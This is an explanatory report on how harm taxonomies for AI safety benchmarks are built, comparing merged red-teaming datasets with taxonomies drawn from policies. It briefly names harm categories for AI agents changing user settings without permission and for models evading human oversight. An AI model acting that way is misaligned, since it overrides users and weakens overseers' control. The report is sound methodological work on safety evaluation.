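# Building harm taxonomies for AI safety benchmarks from existing datasets or from policies and regulations

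## What do "bottom-up" and "top-down" mean when a harm taxonomy is built?

A safety benchmark tests how AI models respond to harmful requests. It has a fixed set of prompts and a rule for scoring the answers, so researchers can compare models on the same requests. Many of the prompts are red-teaming prompts, which a person or another AI model has written to draw out an answer the model should withhold, such as help with a fraud. A human or automated judge reads each answer and decides whether the model refused or complied. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% reduce safety to a pass/fail rate of this sort.

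A benchmark's prompts are based on a harm taxonomy, an organised list of the kinds of harm the benchmark tests for. The taxonomy usually has a few broad categories that split into finer ones, the finest of which are called leaf categories. It matters because a benchmark can only find harms that somebody thought to write prompts for. Yu and colleagues classified 170 of their 210 benchmarks (81%) as testing only for known risks that the builders had defined in advance.

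Builders get such a list in two main ways. Some merge the categories of existing red-teaming datasets. Others start from government regulations and usage policies, which are the rules a company publishes on what people may not do with its AI models. "Bottom-up" is a natural name for the dataset route and "top-down" for the policy route, but researchers also use both terms for something else.

### Why merging datasets forces a choice

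Datasets can be hard to combine because their categories differ in breadth. *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of one earlier dataset with the broad category "Illegal Items" and another with the narrower categories "Theft" and "Illegal Drug Use". If a builder merges the two and keeps all three categories, a request for help with buying illegal drugs could fit under either "Illegal Items" or "Illegal Drug Use".

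If the builder puts everything under "Illegal Items", the benchmark can no longer show whether a model handles drugs worse than theft. If the builder keeps the narrower categories, someone has to reread and re-sort every prompt under "Illegal Items", and some of those prompts will concern neither theft nor drugs. If the builder keeps both sets of categories, a prompt's label depends on which dataset it came from. Neither dataset has a category for "Legal Advice" or "Political Campaigning", which other datasets include.

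So the builder needs a unified taxonomy, a single list of categories to replace the sources' different lists. Xie and colleagues settled on 44 fine categories for ten earlier datasets, partly because what counts as "illegal activities" depends on place and time. Hate speech, for example, can be a crime in Germany but is often constitutionally protected in the United States. With fine categories, a developer who thinks legal advice is acceptable can ignore that one category and keep the rest. More basically, a unified taxonomy makes it possible to compare how many prompts the datasets contain on each topic. Xie and colleagues found that the earlier datasets together had roughly a third as many prompts on self-harm as on fraud.

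### One pair of labels, two questions

The standard example of a taxonomy built from policies is *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024), whose 314 leaf categories come from eight government and 16 company policies. *RealHarm* (Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes AIR-Bench, the benchmark built on that taxonomy, as "a top-down approach", but the method section of *AIR 2024* describes "a systematic, bottom-up approach".

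Both descriptions are fair. Le Jeune and colleagues have the material in mind: regulations and corporate policies, as opposed to failures that have actually happened. The AIR 2024 researchers have the direction of work in mind, since they read the policies line by line and let the categories come out of the text. The labels run together two questions that have separate answers:

- Which material does the builder read, datasets or policies?
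- How do the categories arise from that material, inductively or deductively?

In social research, "coding" means attaching labels to pieces of text. In inductive coding, the reader starts without a list, creates labels while reading, and then groups related labels into categories. In deductive coding, the reader starts with a finished list of categories and decides which one each passage falls under. Only deductive coding can leave a category empty in the material being coded, because inductive categories are built from passages in that material.

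Examples exist for all four combinations of answers. *Surfacing Semantic Orthogonality Across Model Safety Benchmarks* (2025) is a fairly pure case of datasets plus induction. It used an algorithm to group prompts from several benchmarks by similarity of meaning, and six harm categories emerged. (The groups had a silhouette score of 0.472, where 1 means perfectly separate, so they are distinguishable, but their boundaries are blurry.) *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) is the best example of datasets plus deduction. It used a language model to sort 194,955 questions from six existing benchmarks into 22 categories from the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The fit is imperfect because those categories are capabilities and tendencies of models, such as evading human oversight, rather than harms.

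Like AIR 2024, *BabelSafe* (2026) derives its categories from policy. This multilingual benchmark used a language model to extract rules from 17 regulatory sources in 13 jurisdictions, then formed categories from the rules. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), a scheme for auditing AI systems, works deductively, keeping a separate list of risks and mapping regulations on to it. It doesn't take categories directly from the law because one legal requirement can cover several properties that an auditor wants to test separately. Article 15 of the EU AI Act, for instance, combines accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

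| Material | Inductive: the builder groups what the material contains | Deductive: the builder fixes the categories first, then sorts the material |
|---|---|---|
| Existing datasets | *Surfacing Semantic Orthogonality Across Model Safety Benchmarks*; largely also Xie and colleagues | Prandi and colleagues (capabilities and tendencies, not harms) |
| Policies and regulations | *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)*; *BabelSafe* | *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy*; the later scoring of company policies in *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* |

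AIR 2024 appears twice because it used company policies in two ways. It drew on them to build its taxonomy, then scored each one against the taxonomy's 45 third-level categories, which is deductive coding.

Other projects also fit both columns. Xie and colleagues started with categories from earlier datasets, then revised them by reading the prompts that fitted none of them. *PsychoSafe* (Barmina, Torrielli and colleagues, 2026) applied a clustering algorithm, a seemingly inductive method, to the category labels of 16 safety benchmarks and to three published taxonomies. But earlier taxonomies also shaped the result, because the algorithm's output depends on its settings. The team tried 672 combinations and aimed for 15 to 20 clusters, since earlier taxonomies had about that level of detail.

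The usual reason for fixing the scheme beforehand, even though the material might not fit it, is to make results comparable. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) describes a small model that flags unsafe text under seven categories. Its developers condensed them from the 12 hazards of AILuminate, a public benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, arguing that results from home-made categories can't be compared across systems. The drawback was in the self-harm category, which they kept separate even though public datasets hold few examples of it, so the model had little to learn from.

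Researchers also build taxonomies from materials other than datasets and policies. Le Jeune and colleagues built ten hazard categories from published reports of chatbot failures. In *Move Fast and Mend Things*, Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) built 12 categories with 47 subcategories from 575,000 Reddit posts about harm from AI, and they call the result bottom-up in contrast to "top-down" expert frameworks. Researchers therefore differ in what they treat as the bottom. The AIR 2024 team starts from policy clauses, Rowe and colleagues from user complaints, and someone merging datasets from prompts.

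From here on, a "bottom-up" taxonomy is one built from the categories and prompts of existing datasets, and a "top-down" taxonomy is one built from usage policies or regulations before anyone collects a prompt. Both terms describe only the source material, and this report uses "inductive" and "deductive" for the other question.

### A general method for building taxonomies

Harm taxonomies are a recent case of an old problem. In information systems research, the field that studies how organisations use computing, the usual reference is Nickerson, Varshney and Muntermann (2013), in *A method for taxonomy development and its application in information systems*. They surveyed 73 papers that proposed new taxonomies and found 27 that had worked inductively and 19 deductively. Another 24 fell under what they call the intuitive approach, meaning that the researchers proposed whatever categories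 made sense to them. (Three did something else.)

Their strict definition of a taxonomy is a set of dimensions, each with at least two characteristics, such that every object has exactly one characteristic in each dimension. For a harm taxonomy, the objects are prompts or policy clauses, and there is normally a single dimension, the kind of harm, whose characteristics are the categories. Each prompt or clause must therefore belong to exactly one category.

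Categories in published harm taxonomies often overlap. *SafetyFlow* (2025) presents a taxonomy that an AI agent generated, with 7, 51 and 265 categories at its three levels, and notes that categories may overlap across the top level. Rowe and colleagues deliberately let one post have several labels. Overlap is hard to avoid because a single request can involve both fraud and a breach of privacy, but it means that category counts can add up to more than the number of prompts.

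The method itself runs in rounds. Before the first round, the builder chooses a "meta-characteristic", the one broad property from which all the categories must follow, and this choice depends on who will use the taxonomy and for what. For harmful prompts it might be the damage an answer could do, or it might be the rule an answer would break. Those two choices could easily produce different lists from the same hundred prompts. The builder also decides in advance when to stop. Each round then goes in one of two directions:

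- **Empirical-to-conceptual.** The builder takes a sample of objects, looks for characteristics that some share and others lack, and groups these into dimensions. This is the inductive direction.
- **Conceptual-to-empirical.** The builder thinks up dimensions and characteristics from prior knowledge, then checks whether real objects have them. This is the deductive direction.

Nickerson and colleagues advise starting from the objects when there is plenty of data but little understanding of the field, and from concepts when the reverse holds. If there is plenty of both, the choice is up to the builder's judgment, and if there is little of either, they advise learning more first. The next round may switch direction, whereas older advice had researchers pick one direction and stop after a single pass. *Taxonomy of User Needs and Actions* (2025), a classification of what people ask of AI chatbots,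 used both directions. Its first two rounds worked up from real dialogues, including 200 that three researchers coded by hand in the second round, and its third started from concepts.

The stopping conditions come in two groups. The objective ones include the definition above and eight further checks:

- The builder has examined all the objects, or a representative sample.
- The last round added no dimension or characteristic.
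- It merged or split none of them either.
- It merged or split no objects.
- Every characteristic has at least one object under it.
- No dimension, no characteristic within a dimension, and no combination of characteristics appears twice (three separate checks).

The subjective conditions are that the taxonomy is concise, robust enough to tell objects apart, comprehensive, extendible, and explanatory rather than merely descriptive. They leave a lot to the builder's judgment. *An Update for Taxonomy Designers* (Kundisch, Muntermann and colleagues, 2021) reviewed how researchers used the method over the following eight years and found that they applied it inconsistently and with little transparency.

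One of the objective checks from Nickerson and colleagues requires the builder to find an object for any empty category or delete the category. In a harm taxonomy, the result depends on whether the objects are policy clauses or test prompts. Each category in AIR 2024 has at least one policy clause under it, so it passes the check for clauses, but it may have no prompt in any dataset and so fail the check for prompts. Because a regulation still applies when nobody has written a prompt about what it forbids, it usually makes more sense for a benchmark builder to write the missing prompts than to delete the category.

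### Coverage, orphan prompts and stability

The two routes can be compared by how comprehensive their taxonomies are. Nickerson and colleagues note that "comprehensive" can mean either that a taxonomy has a place for every known object or that it includes every dimension that matters. They expect taxonomies built from data to do well in the first sense and taxonomies built from concepts to do well in the second. For harm taxonomies, both can be measured numerically.

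**Coverage** measures a taxonomy, or a benchmark, against a reference list, which is some outside list of harms:

coverage = categories of the reference list that the taxonomy or benchmark includes ÷ all categories of the reference list

The formula leaves open how to count partial matches, so a coverage figure means little without the counting rule. Rowe and colleagues compared their Reddit taxonomy with the 24 categories of the MIT AI Risk Repository, which experts assembled from the research literature. They judged that their taxonomy fully covered 13 categories, partly covered 8 and missed 3. Counting only full matches gives 54% coverage. Giving partial matches half credit, as the AIR 2024 researchers do when they score company policies, gives 71%, and giving them full credit gives 88%.

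Coverage also doesn't measure how many questions each category has. Prandi and colleagues found at least one question for 17 of their 22 categories, or 77%. Autonomy, with five questions, counts as much toward that figure as the tendency to hallucinate, with more than 100,000.

**The orphan rate** looks at things from the side of the prompts. An orphan prompt is one that fits none of the taxonomy's categories:

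orphan rate = prompts without a category ÷ all prompts

The opposite of an orphan prompt is an **empty category**, one for which the available datasets contain no prompts. Either problem can occur without the other. Suppose, for example, that a builder has 100 prompts: 25 on fraud, 20 on malware, 18 on hate speech, 15 on sexual content, 12 on weapons and 10 on self-harm.

Taxonomy A has ten categories. Six match the topics just listed, and the other four are voter deception, unlicensed medical advice, unlawful surveillance and animal cruelty. Every prompt fits a category, so the orphan rate is zero, but the last four categories contain no prompts.

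Taxonomy B also has ten categories. It splits fraud into phishing (9 prompts), investment scams (10) and identity theft (6), malware into ransomware (8) and spyware (12), and hate speech by target into race (7), religion (6) and gender (5). Sexual content and weapons remain single categories. All ten categories contain prompts, but none covers the 10 prompts on self-harm. A builder could produce this taxonomy by drawing its categories from datasets full of fraud and malware and then adding a new dataset on self-harm.

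| | Taxonomy A | Taxonomy B |
|---|---|---|
| Empty categories | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Orphan rate | 0% | 10% |
| Coverage by the taxonomy | 10 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Coverage by the 100 prompts, once sorted | 6 of 10 | 5 of 10 |

The two coverage rows use Taxonomy A's own ten categories as the reference list, which is the most favourable choice for A. Even so, A's coverage drops from 100% to 60% when we count only the categories the benchmark can test, rather than all those it lists. A reference list that separated ransomware from spyware would favour B.

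The orphan rate is also easy to game. Suppose the builder of Taxonomy B adds an eleventh category, "other harmful requests", as a catch-all for prompts that fit nowhere else. The ten self-harm prompts go there and the rate falls to zero, but the taxonomy still has no category for self-harm. An orphan rate is therefore only informative alongside the number of prompts in catch-all categories.

**Stability** is how far a taxonomy's categories, and the prompts assigned to them, stay the same from one version to the next. It has no single agreed formula, partly because categories and assignments can change separately. If the next version of Taxonomy B merges its three hate-speech categories into one, seven of the ten old categories remain and 18 prompts need a new label. If it instead keeps all ten names but redefines "investment scams" so that half its prompts now belong under phishing, the list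 looks the same, but a model's score on either category is no longer comparable with earlier scores.

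## How is a taxonomy built from existing datasets?

SORRY-Bench, Xie and colleagues' test of whether models refuse unsafe requests, is the clearest example of a bottom-up taxonomy. Its categories come from ten earlier datasets by the paper's count, though the citation lists eleven papers. These datasets differ in how finely they categorize prompts. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful instructions, has no categories, while Do-Not-Answer sorts its 939 prompts into 61 types of risk.

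### From ten datasets to 44 categories

In the first of two stages, the researchers combined the datasets' category lists and split the categories that were too broad. For example, they replaced "Illegal Activities", a single category in several datasets, with narrower ones such as "Fraud" and "Animal-related Crimes". The resulting draft list came mostly from the datasets' own labels.

In the second stage they tried the draft out on the prompts themselves, in a loop:

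1. GPT-4, an OpenAI model, read each pooled prompt and gave it one category from the draft list, or "Others" if nothing fitted.
2. Four of the authors read every prompt under "Others" and discussed whether the list needed a new category or a finer split of an old one.
3. They changed the list and repeated the process.
4. They stopped when all four agreed that nothing needed changing.

GPT-4's instructions listed the category names, some with a few words of explanation, but gave no worked examples. GPT-4 also had to pick "Others" whenever it was unsure or the prompt was neutral or unclear, so the "Others" set that went to the four authors contained both prompts that fit no category and prompts that were just vague.

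People wrote the categories and decided every change to the list. GPT-4 sorted prompts into those categories, and no clustering algorithm was used.

Human review covered only the prompts that GPT-4 had set aside, so nobody rechecked those it had put in a slightly wrong category. A category could also grow far too broad without anyone noticing, as long as GPT-4 kept assigning prompts to it. The procedure is therefore probably better at finding missing categories than overly broad ones.

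The result was 44 leaf categories in four domains:

| Domain | Leaf categories | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech generation | 5 | Personal insults, defamation |
| Assistance with crimes or torts | 19 | Fraud, self-harm, environmental crimes |
| Potentially inappropriate topics | 15 | Fake news, military use, promotion of a religion |
| Potentially unqualified advice | 5 | Medical, financial and legal advice |

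The domains are less purely bottom-up than the categories under them. Xie and colleagues grouped the 44 categories by the nature of the harm, the practice of earlier datasets and AI developers' safety policies. The third domain exists largely because companies disagree about what to allow. For example, OpenAI's guidelines allow advice on adult content, and Anthropic's don't. The fourth covers advice that some developers consider risky because their models lack the qualifications to give it. The grouping is odd in places. Defamation, for example, is clearly a tort (a civil wrong), but it is listed under hate speech.

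The researchers also cite their test results as support for the four domains. Most models refused nearly everything in the first two domains and varied a lot in the third, and only Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash refused everything in the fourth. But one might expect that pattern anyway, since developers train their models to follow their own policies. A grouping drawn partly from those policies would match the models' behaviour even if it were a poor way to divide up harms.

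### From 44 categories to 440 prompts

The team used the sorted pool as a source of prompts for the benchmark. It held 3,656 prompts, an average of about 83 per category, but they were spread so unevenly that many categories had too few left for a balanced benchmark after the team removed duplicates and poor-quality prompts.

Nine people therefore collected the final set by hand. Each took about five categories and had to find ten prompts per category, adapting them from the bank where possible and writing new ones otherwise. The guidelines asked for specific requests with a clear unsafe intention, phrased as commands. That gave 440 prompts, of which only 26 (5.9%) are identical to an earlier one.

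Exact matches are a strict test, so the researchers also measured looser resemblance with the Jaccard index, which is the number of distinct words two prompts share divided by the number of distinct words across both. The average similarity between each new prompt and its closest match in the earlier datasets was 44.5%, and 75 of the 440 prompts scored above 80%.

Xie and colleagues take the average to mean that less than half of a prompt's words overlap with any earlier prompt. This isn't quite right, because the index divides the number of shared words by the number of distinct words in the two prompts combined. If two prompts have 13 distinct words each and share 8, they have 18 distinct words combined, so the index is 44%, even though 62% of the words in each prompt also appear in the other. Some of the difference between the new and earlier prompts will also come from rewriting questions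 as commands. Still, most of the prompts are new or heavily altered, and SORRY-Bench takes little from the earlier datasets beyond their range of topics.

### Merging instead of splitting

In *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026) built GuardZoo to test guardrails, which are separate models that screen what goes into and comes out of a chatbot. They took 32,460 conversations from nine datasets and merged the datasets' categories in two steps. First they merged categories that meant roughly the same thing under different names, which left 19. Then they merged categories that often occurred together, such as hate speech and discrimination, which left 15.

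Some of the nine datasets only mark a conversation as safe or unsafe, and mapping the others' labels directly onto the new list would have introduced mismatches, so every conversation was relabelled. Three models from different companies independently judged whether each conversation was safe and named any categories it violated. All three agreed on both points for 20,133 conversations, and those labels were kept. Human annotators decided the other 12,327.

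The disputed items make up 38% of the total, a large share for a list of only 15 categories. The rule was strict, since an item went to a person if even one model named one extra category. Even so, the share suggests that a merged list doesn't make the boundaries between categories obvious. Some of the 20,133 agreed labels may also be wrong, because the three models could all make the same mistake and the annotators in the second phase judged only the disputed items.

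GuardZoo also allows a conversation to have several labels, and 5,776 of its 16,423 unsafe conversations (35%) do. In SORRY-Bench, GPT-4 had to choose one label for each prompt. If overlap is anywhere near as common in SORRY-Bench's pool of prompts, many of them could reasonably have gone in a second category, and the prompt counts per category depend partly on which one GPT-4 chose.

Some of the 15 categories contain few conversations. Among the unsafe conversations with a single label, 2,259 fall under hate speech, discrimination and harassment but only 70 under child abuse. Xie and colleagues had faced the same problem and wrote new prompts until every category had ten prompts, whereas Mo and colleagues kept the imbalance of their sources.

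A test of their own guardrail system suggests another difficulty. They trained it on conversations from seven of the nine datasets and scored its choice of categories from 0 to 100, with penalties for both missed and wrong labels. The largest version averaged 71 across the 15 categories on new conversations from those seven datasets, but only 30 on conversations from the other two.

The score may drop because conversations under the same heading still look quite different from one dataset to another. Rare categories probably explain some of the drop too, since the score falls less, from 72 to 53, when every label counts equally instead of every category.

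*A Taxonomy of Safety* (Rastegar, Hangya and colleagues, 2026) also harmonises existing resources into a two-level taxonomy, partly to help people choose among benchmarks and categorise future ones.

Because most of the source material is in English, datasets for all the top-level categories were translated into French, German, Italian and Spanish. Native speakers reviewed a sample and found no major cultural mismatches, which is encouraging, though all four languages come from Western Europe. Translating English prompts can show whether the existing categories make sense elsewhere, but it can't reveal a harm that matters to Italian speakers and that no English dataset included.

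Any such harmonisation needs rules for labels that don't match, and *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) sets out some useful ones. Its corpus uses at least ten labelling schemes that aren't equivalent, which the paper maps on to six categories fixed in advance. If a label spans two categories, the paper records it under both and flags the split. One Hausa dataset, for example, has a single "offensive" label that covers both hate speech and harassment. If a label fits none of the six, the paper records it as outside the framework. It also keeps the original wording of every label, so that a reader who disagrees can redo the mapping. It calls each mapping "a documented judgment, not a measurement", which seems right for the other projects here too.

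### Grouping prompts by meaning

Clustering algorithms seem to avoid some of this judgement. First, an embedding model turns each prompt into a list of numbers, so that prompts with similar meanings get similar lists. A clustering algorithm then treats each list as a point in space and groups nearby points.

The usual algorithm is k-means. The researcher chooses the number of clusters, k, and the algorithm places k centres among the points. It then assigns each point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its points, and repeats these two steps until the assignments stop changing.

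The six clusters in *Surfacing Semantic Orthogonality Across Model Safety Benchmarks* came from applying k-means to prompts from five benchmarks. Their silhouette score of 0.472 compares two distances for each prompt *i*:

s(i) = (b(i) − a(i)) / max(a(i), b(i))

Here a(i) is the average distance from the prompt to the other prompts in its own cluster, and b(i) is the average distance to the prompts in the nearest other cluster. If a prompt is on average 2 units from the prompts in its own cluster and 5 from those in the nearest other cluster, it scores (5 − 2)/5 = 0.6. It scores 0 if the two distances are equal, and below 0 if it's closer to the other cluster. The overall score is the average over all prompts.

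An average of 0.472 is what you would get if every prompt were about 1.9 times as far from the nearest other cluster as from its own. A common rule of thumb treats anything above 0.5 as reasonable structure and 0.25 to 0.5 as weak. (The paper's other passages give 0.470 and 0.455, which changes nothing.)

The score somewhat overstates how distinct the clusters are. The researchers reduced the embeddings from hundreds of dimensions to two before clustering, using a method they acknowledge can distort distances, and the score measures separation only in those two dimensions. They also tried several combinations of embedding model, reduction method and distance measure, and chose this one partly because it scored among the highest.

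People also had to choose the number of clusters. The elbow method, a standard aid, measures how spread out the points are within their clusters. Adding clusters always reduces this spread, so the researcher looks for the elbow, the point after which another cluster reduces it only slightly. The elbow was at five clusters, and the silhouette score was highest at six. The team chose six, partly because an existing taxonomy from the Aegis 2.0 dataset had led them to expect a larger number.

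The cluster names also came from the taxonomy of Aegis 2.0, one of the five benchmarks in the analysis. For each of the six clusters, the researchers gave GPT-4 four prompts and asked it to choose a label from the Aegis 2.0 list or "Other", which it never used. The names were therefore based on 24 prompts, while the planned sample was 8,175. An algorithm found the clusters, but if one had involved a harm missing from Aegis 2.0, GPT-4 would have had no specific name to give it.

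The clusters may reflect the style and format of the prompts as well as the type of harm, because an embedding can pick up all of these. The benchmark from the company Gretel focuses heavily on privacy, and WildGuardMix emphasises self-harm. Those two also have by far the longest prompts, with medians above 700 characters, against 55 to 136 for the other three. A "privacy" cluster may therefore partly be a cluster of long prompts in Gretel's house style. The researchers mention differences in length as a possible confound.

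Texts with similar meanings can differ in how harmful they are. A fundraising letter for a real charity and one for a fake charity would lie close together in the embedding space, though only the second is fraud.

Two smaller studies show how much the resulting taxonomy depends on the set-up. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues, 2024) used k-means to cluster prompts from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset. Anthropic had asked crowdworkers to elicit harmful answers from a model without defining harm, so the clusters show what ordinary people took the word to mean. The ten topics included theft, racist language, drugs, harmful pranks, "Other Illegal Activities" and "Irrelevant", which covered prompts such as a question about whether time only flows forward. K-means has no "Others" option, so it assigns every prompt to a cluster. In this case, some of the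 prompts that fitted no other topic were similar enough to form their own cluster, which a person then had to recognise and name.

Chern, Fan and Liu (2024), in *Combating Adversarial Attacks with Multi-Agent Debate*, clustered a small selection of prompts from a different set of attacks on Anthropic's models. They used the elbow method to settle on four clusters and named them by reading the prompts. Four clusters may well have been enough to compare how models handled different kinds of attack, which was their only aim, but would be far too coarse for a harm taxonomy.

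### What the earlier authors chose to test

Every version of the bottom-up method can find only the harms that appear in the pooled prompts. The loop in SORRY-Bench can find a missing category only if at least one pooled prompt belongs to it, and a clustering algorithm can group only the prompts it is given.

GuardZoo has a category called "Agent Safety", which covers AI systems that take actions such as changing a user's settings without permission. SORRY-Bench has no equivalent among its 44 categories. GuardZoo's pool of source datasets included some about AI agents, whereas SORRY-Bench drew on datasets of requests to chatbots, so even a careful second stage could not have produced the category.

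People sometimes choose which datasets to reuse for reasons other than the range of harms they cover. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) reports interviews with 22 practitioners, ten of whom had reused existing datasets. Some took what was available at the time. One chose a dataset because earlier papers had used it, which makes results easier to compare. Another sampled mostly prompts about illegal activity, which they considered the most important and straightforward, and gave less weight to fake news about celebrities.

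The practitioners interviewed rarely challenged a dataset's definition of harm. One did, removing 100 copyright prompts from HarmBench, another common benchmark, because its labels didn't match his understanding of a copyright violation. Most of the 22 interviewees were PhD students and only three worked in industry, so the findings reflect academic practice more than what companies do internally.

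A category taken from an existing dataset can also cover much less than its name suggests. *Holistic Automated Red Teaming for Large Language Models* (2024) examined the 148 self-harm prompts in BeaverTails, a dataset with 14 harm categories. Most of them concerned a few behaviours, chiefly suicide, and emotional harm was almost absent. The paper compared them with about 10,000 self-harm prompts generated evenly from its own detailed taxonomy. That set was bound to look better spread, but the gap in BeaverTails is still real.

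Red-teaming datasets are unlikely to include harms that don't begin with a harmful request. In the Reddit posts that Rowe and colleagues analysed, for example, people described grief after a company discontinued their AI companion, and extra work after an employer adopted AI too early. These omissions matter little for a benchmark that tests refusals, but merging prompt datasets won't produce a general list of AI harms.

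Builders can add material that the pooled datasets lack, but doing so departs from the bottom-up method. De Sá, de Senna and colleagues combined AdvBench, HarmBench and JailbreakBench in *UnifiedBench*, an undergraduate research project. They wanted a category for chatbots that stray outside their assigned role, such as a customer-service bot that gives political opinions. The three datasets had too few examples, so they wrote ten prompts themselves.

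### Datasets that copy one another

Ten datasets may contain far fewer than ten independent judgements, because some datasets reuse prompts from others. Of the earlier datasets that Xie and colleagues survey, six take at least some of their prompts from other datasets. Xie and colleagues cite three of those six (HEx-PHI, FFT and StrongREJECT) for their own pool.

JailbreakBench records where each of its 100 harmful behaviours came from. De Sá and colleagues counted 18 from AdvBench, 27 from HarmBench or a related competition, and 55 originals. When they merged the three datasets, they dropped 20 JailbreakBench behaviours that were already in the other two. The other 25 borrowed behaviours stayed in, presumably because they had new wording or came from material outside the merged sets. Removing duplicates doesn't make the remaining prompts independent.

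Overlap between datasets matters less for the list of categories, since a single prompt can justify a category, than it does when a builder treats repetition as agreement. De Sá and colleagues kept a distinction between categories only if AdvBench, HarmBench and JailbreakBench all had a meaningful number of examples. This removed "Economic Harm" and "Government Decision-Making" as separate categories because only JailbreakBench had them. But De Sá and colleagues also point out that the three datasets are related. The HarmBench paper describes its dataset as an extension of AdvBench, and JailbreakBench draws on both. The rule may therefore keep a topic that began as one team's idea and was carried into the later datasets, while dropping the only real addition in the newest one.

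Copying categories from existing datasets can also bring in policies indirectly. JailbreakBench's ten categories follow OpenAI's usage policies, so a builder who works bottom-up by merging it with other datasets still includes OpenAI's rules in the taxonomy, as they stood when JailbreakBench was built.

### How fine should the categories be?

Nothing in the prompts settles how many categories there ought to be. The four projects below reached very different numbers, even though their pools overlap:

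| Project | Datasets | How the categories arose | Finest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | 10 | Researchers split broad categories and reviewed misfits | 44 |
| Mo and colleagues | 9 | Researchers merged similar and co-occurring categories | 15 |
| de Sá and colleagues | 3 | Researchers merged categories with the same mechanism of harm | 7 |
| *Surfacing Semantic Orthogonality Across Model Safety Benchmarks* | 5 | k-means, with the number of clusters chosen by the researchers | 6 |

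AdvBench and HarmBench supplied 720 of UnifiedBench's 810 prompts, and both are also in the SORRY-Bench pool. Yet Xie and colleagues split up the "illegal activities" category for SORRY-Bench, while de Sá and colleagues kept it in UnifiedBench as a last resort for prompts that fitted nowhere more specific. De Sá and colleagues also merged copyright violations and sexual content into it, reasoning that all of these test whether a model will comply with a request it should refuse on legal or normative grounds.

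The two teams had different meta-characteristics, to use the term from Nickerson and colleagues. One team focused on the subject of a request and the other on the mechanism of harm. Each list suits its purpose, but a developer can't use the second to learn how a model handles copyright.

GuardZoo and the clustering study also share most of their material. Aegis 2.0, WildGuardMix and BeaverTails make up 63% of GuardZoo's conversations and are three of the five benchmarks in the clustering study. Yet GuardZoo has 15 categories and the clustering study has six. The rest of their data differed, so the method can't account for the whole gap, but GuardZoo's extra datasets on AI agents directly explain only one of the additional categories. Most of the others, such as animal abuse and copyright, are topics that a person might well list separately but that an algorithm that sorts data into six large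 groups would have to include in one of them.

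## How is a taxonomy built from policies and regulations?

*AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* is the most detailed example of a top-down taxonomy. It extracts every risk named in 24 selected documents and groups these risks into broader and broader categories.

### Choosing the documents

Eight of the documents come from governments. The European Union issued two, the AI Act and the General Data Protection Regulation, and the United States issued one, the October 2023 executive order on AI. The other five are Chinese and cover recommendation algorithms, synthetic media such as deepfakes, ethics review of research, and generative AI services (a set of rules and a supporting technical document).

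The other 16 are company policies from nine AI developers. Some apply to everything a company offers, and others only to a single model that people can download and run themselves, such as Meta's Llama 3. The team used both OpenAI's 2023 policy and the version that replaced it in January 2024, so the taxonomy could still include a category based on a ban that OpenAI had dropped.

The team left out policies from Microsoft, Amazon, Alibaba and 01.AI because they were too general to add any new category. It also left out industry standards and checklists that describe a safe system without naming particular risks, and frameworks such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which a company uses to decide whether to release a model. Such frameworks cover a model's capabilities, whereas the team wanted to collect the uses that companies legally prohibit, since these are easiest to compare with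 binding prohibitions in government policy.

These exclusions probably do little harm to the taxonomy. A vague policy adds nothing to a list of specific risks, and usage policies already prohibit the weapons and hacking uses that release frameworks cover. But the paper also concludes that company policies name more kinds of risk than regulations do, and that comparison is less reliable because the team picked the company policies for their detail.

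Even after the documents are chosen, matching a law to a list of categories takes a lot of judgement, including about which parts of the law count. The AI Act has binding articles and recitals, which explain the law's aims but impose no duties. The AIR 2024 researchers matched EU law to 23 of their 45 third-level categories when they included the recitals, but found only 7 when they counted just the risks that come with mandatory requirements under the Act. *AIR-BENCH 2024* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) counts 11 categories for the Act's high-risk and unacceptable uses, even though all nine AIR 2024 researchers also worked on that paper.

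### From a clause to a category

The researchers read the policies line by line without language models or summarisation tools, because these can invent content. They grouped related passages, named the specific risks, and reworded them so that different phrasings of the same risk would share a category. They don't report in the method section how often two people reading the same policy would extract the same risks, so it's hard to know how repeatable the process is.

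Their main example is professional advice. OpenAI's policy prohibits tailored legal, medical or financial advice that no qualified professional has reviewed. Google's policy for its Gemma models prohibits the unlicensed practice of any profession, including law, medicine, accounting and finance. It separately prohibits misleading claims of expertise in areas such as government services.

Both policies cover legal, medical and financial advice, though in different words, so each of these became a shared leaf category. A single mention in one document is enough to create a leaf category, so accounting and government services also became leaf categories, although they appear only in Google's policy.

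The researchers then grouped upwards. The five kinds of advice went under "advice in heavily regulated industries". That category joined "automated decision-making" and "autonomous unsafe operation of systems" under "operational misuses", which in turn became part of "system and operational risks". The full taxonomy has this shape:

| Top level | Second-level categories | Third-level categories | Leaf categories |
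|---|---|---|---|
| System and operational risks | 2 | 6 | 38 |
| Content safety risks | 5 | 17 | 79 |
| Societal risks | 5 | 14 | 52 |
| Legal and rights-related risks | 4 | 8 | 145 |
| **Total** | **16** | **45** | **314** |

A single mention is enough to include a category, so some categories have little support. Only Stability AI, which makes image generators, had a policy that specifically covered non-consensual nudity. No company policy covered harm to workers, which is in the taxonomy because of the US executive order. The single-mention rule is sensible for a team that wants to miss nothing, but it means a category's presence isn't evidence of wide agreement.

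### Multiplying terms

Legal and rights-related risks make up 46% of the leaf categories, mostly because of how the categories were counted. For privacy, the taxonomy pairs every prohibited activity with every type of sensitive data, such as health and location data, which gives 72 leaf categories.

They did the same for discrimination. The documents name 20 protected characteristics, from race and religion to occupation and genetic information. Crossing these with the prohibited activities gave 60 leaf categories, which implies three activities:

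3 activities × 20 characteristics = 60 leaf categories

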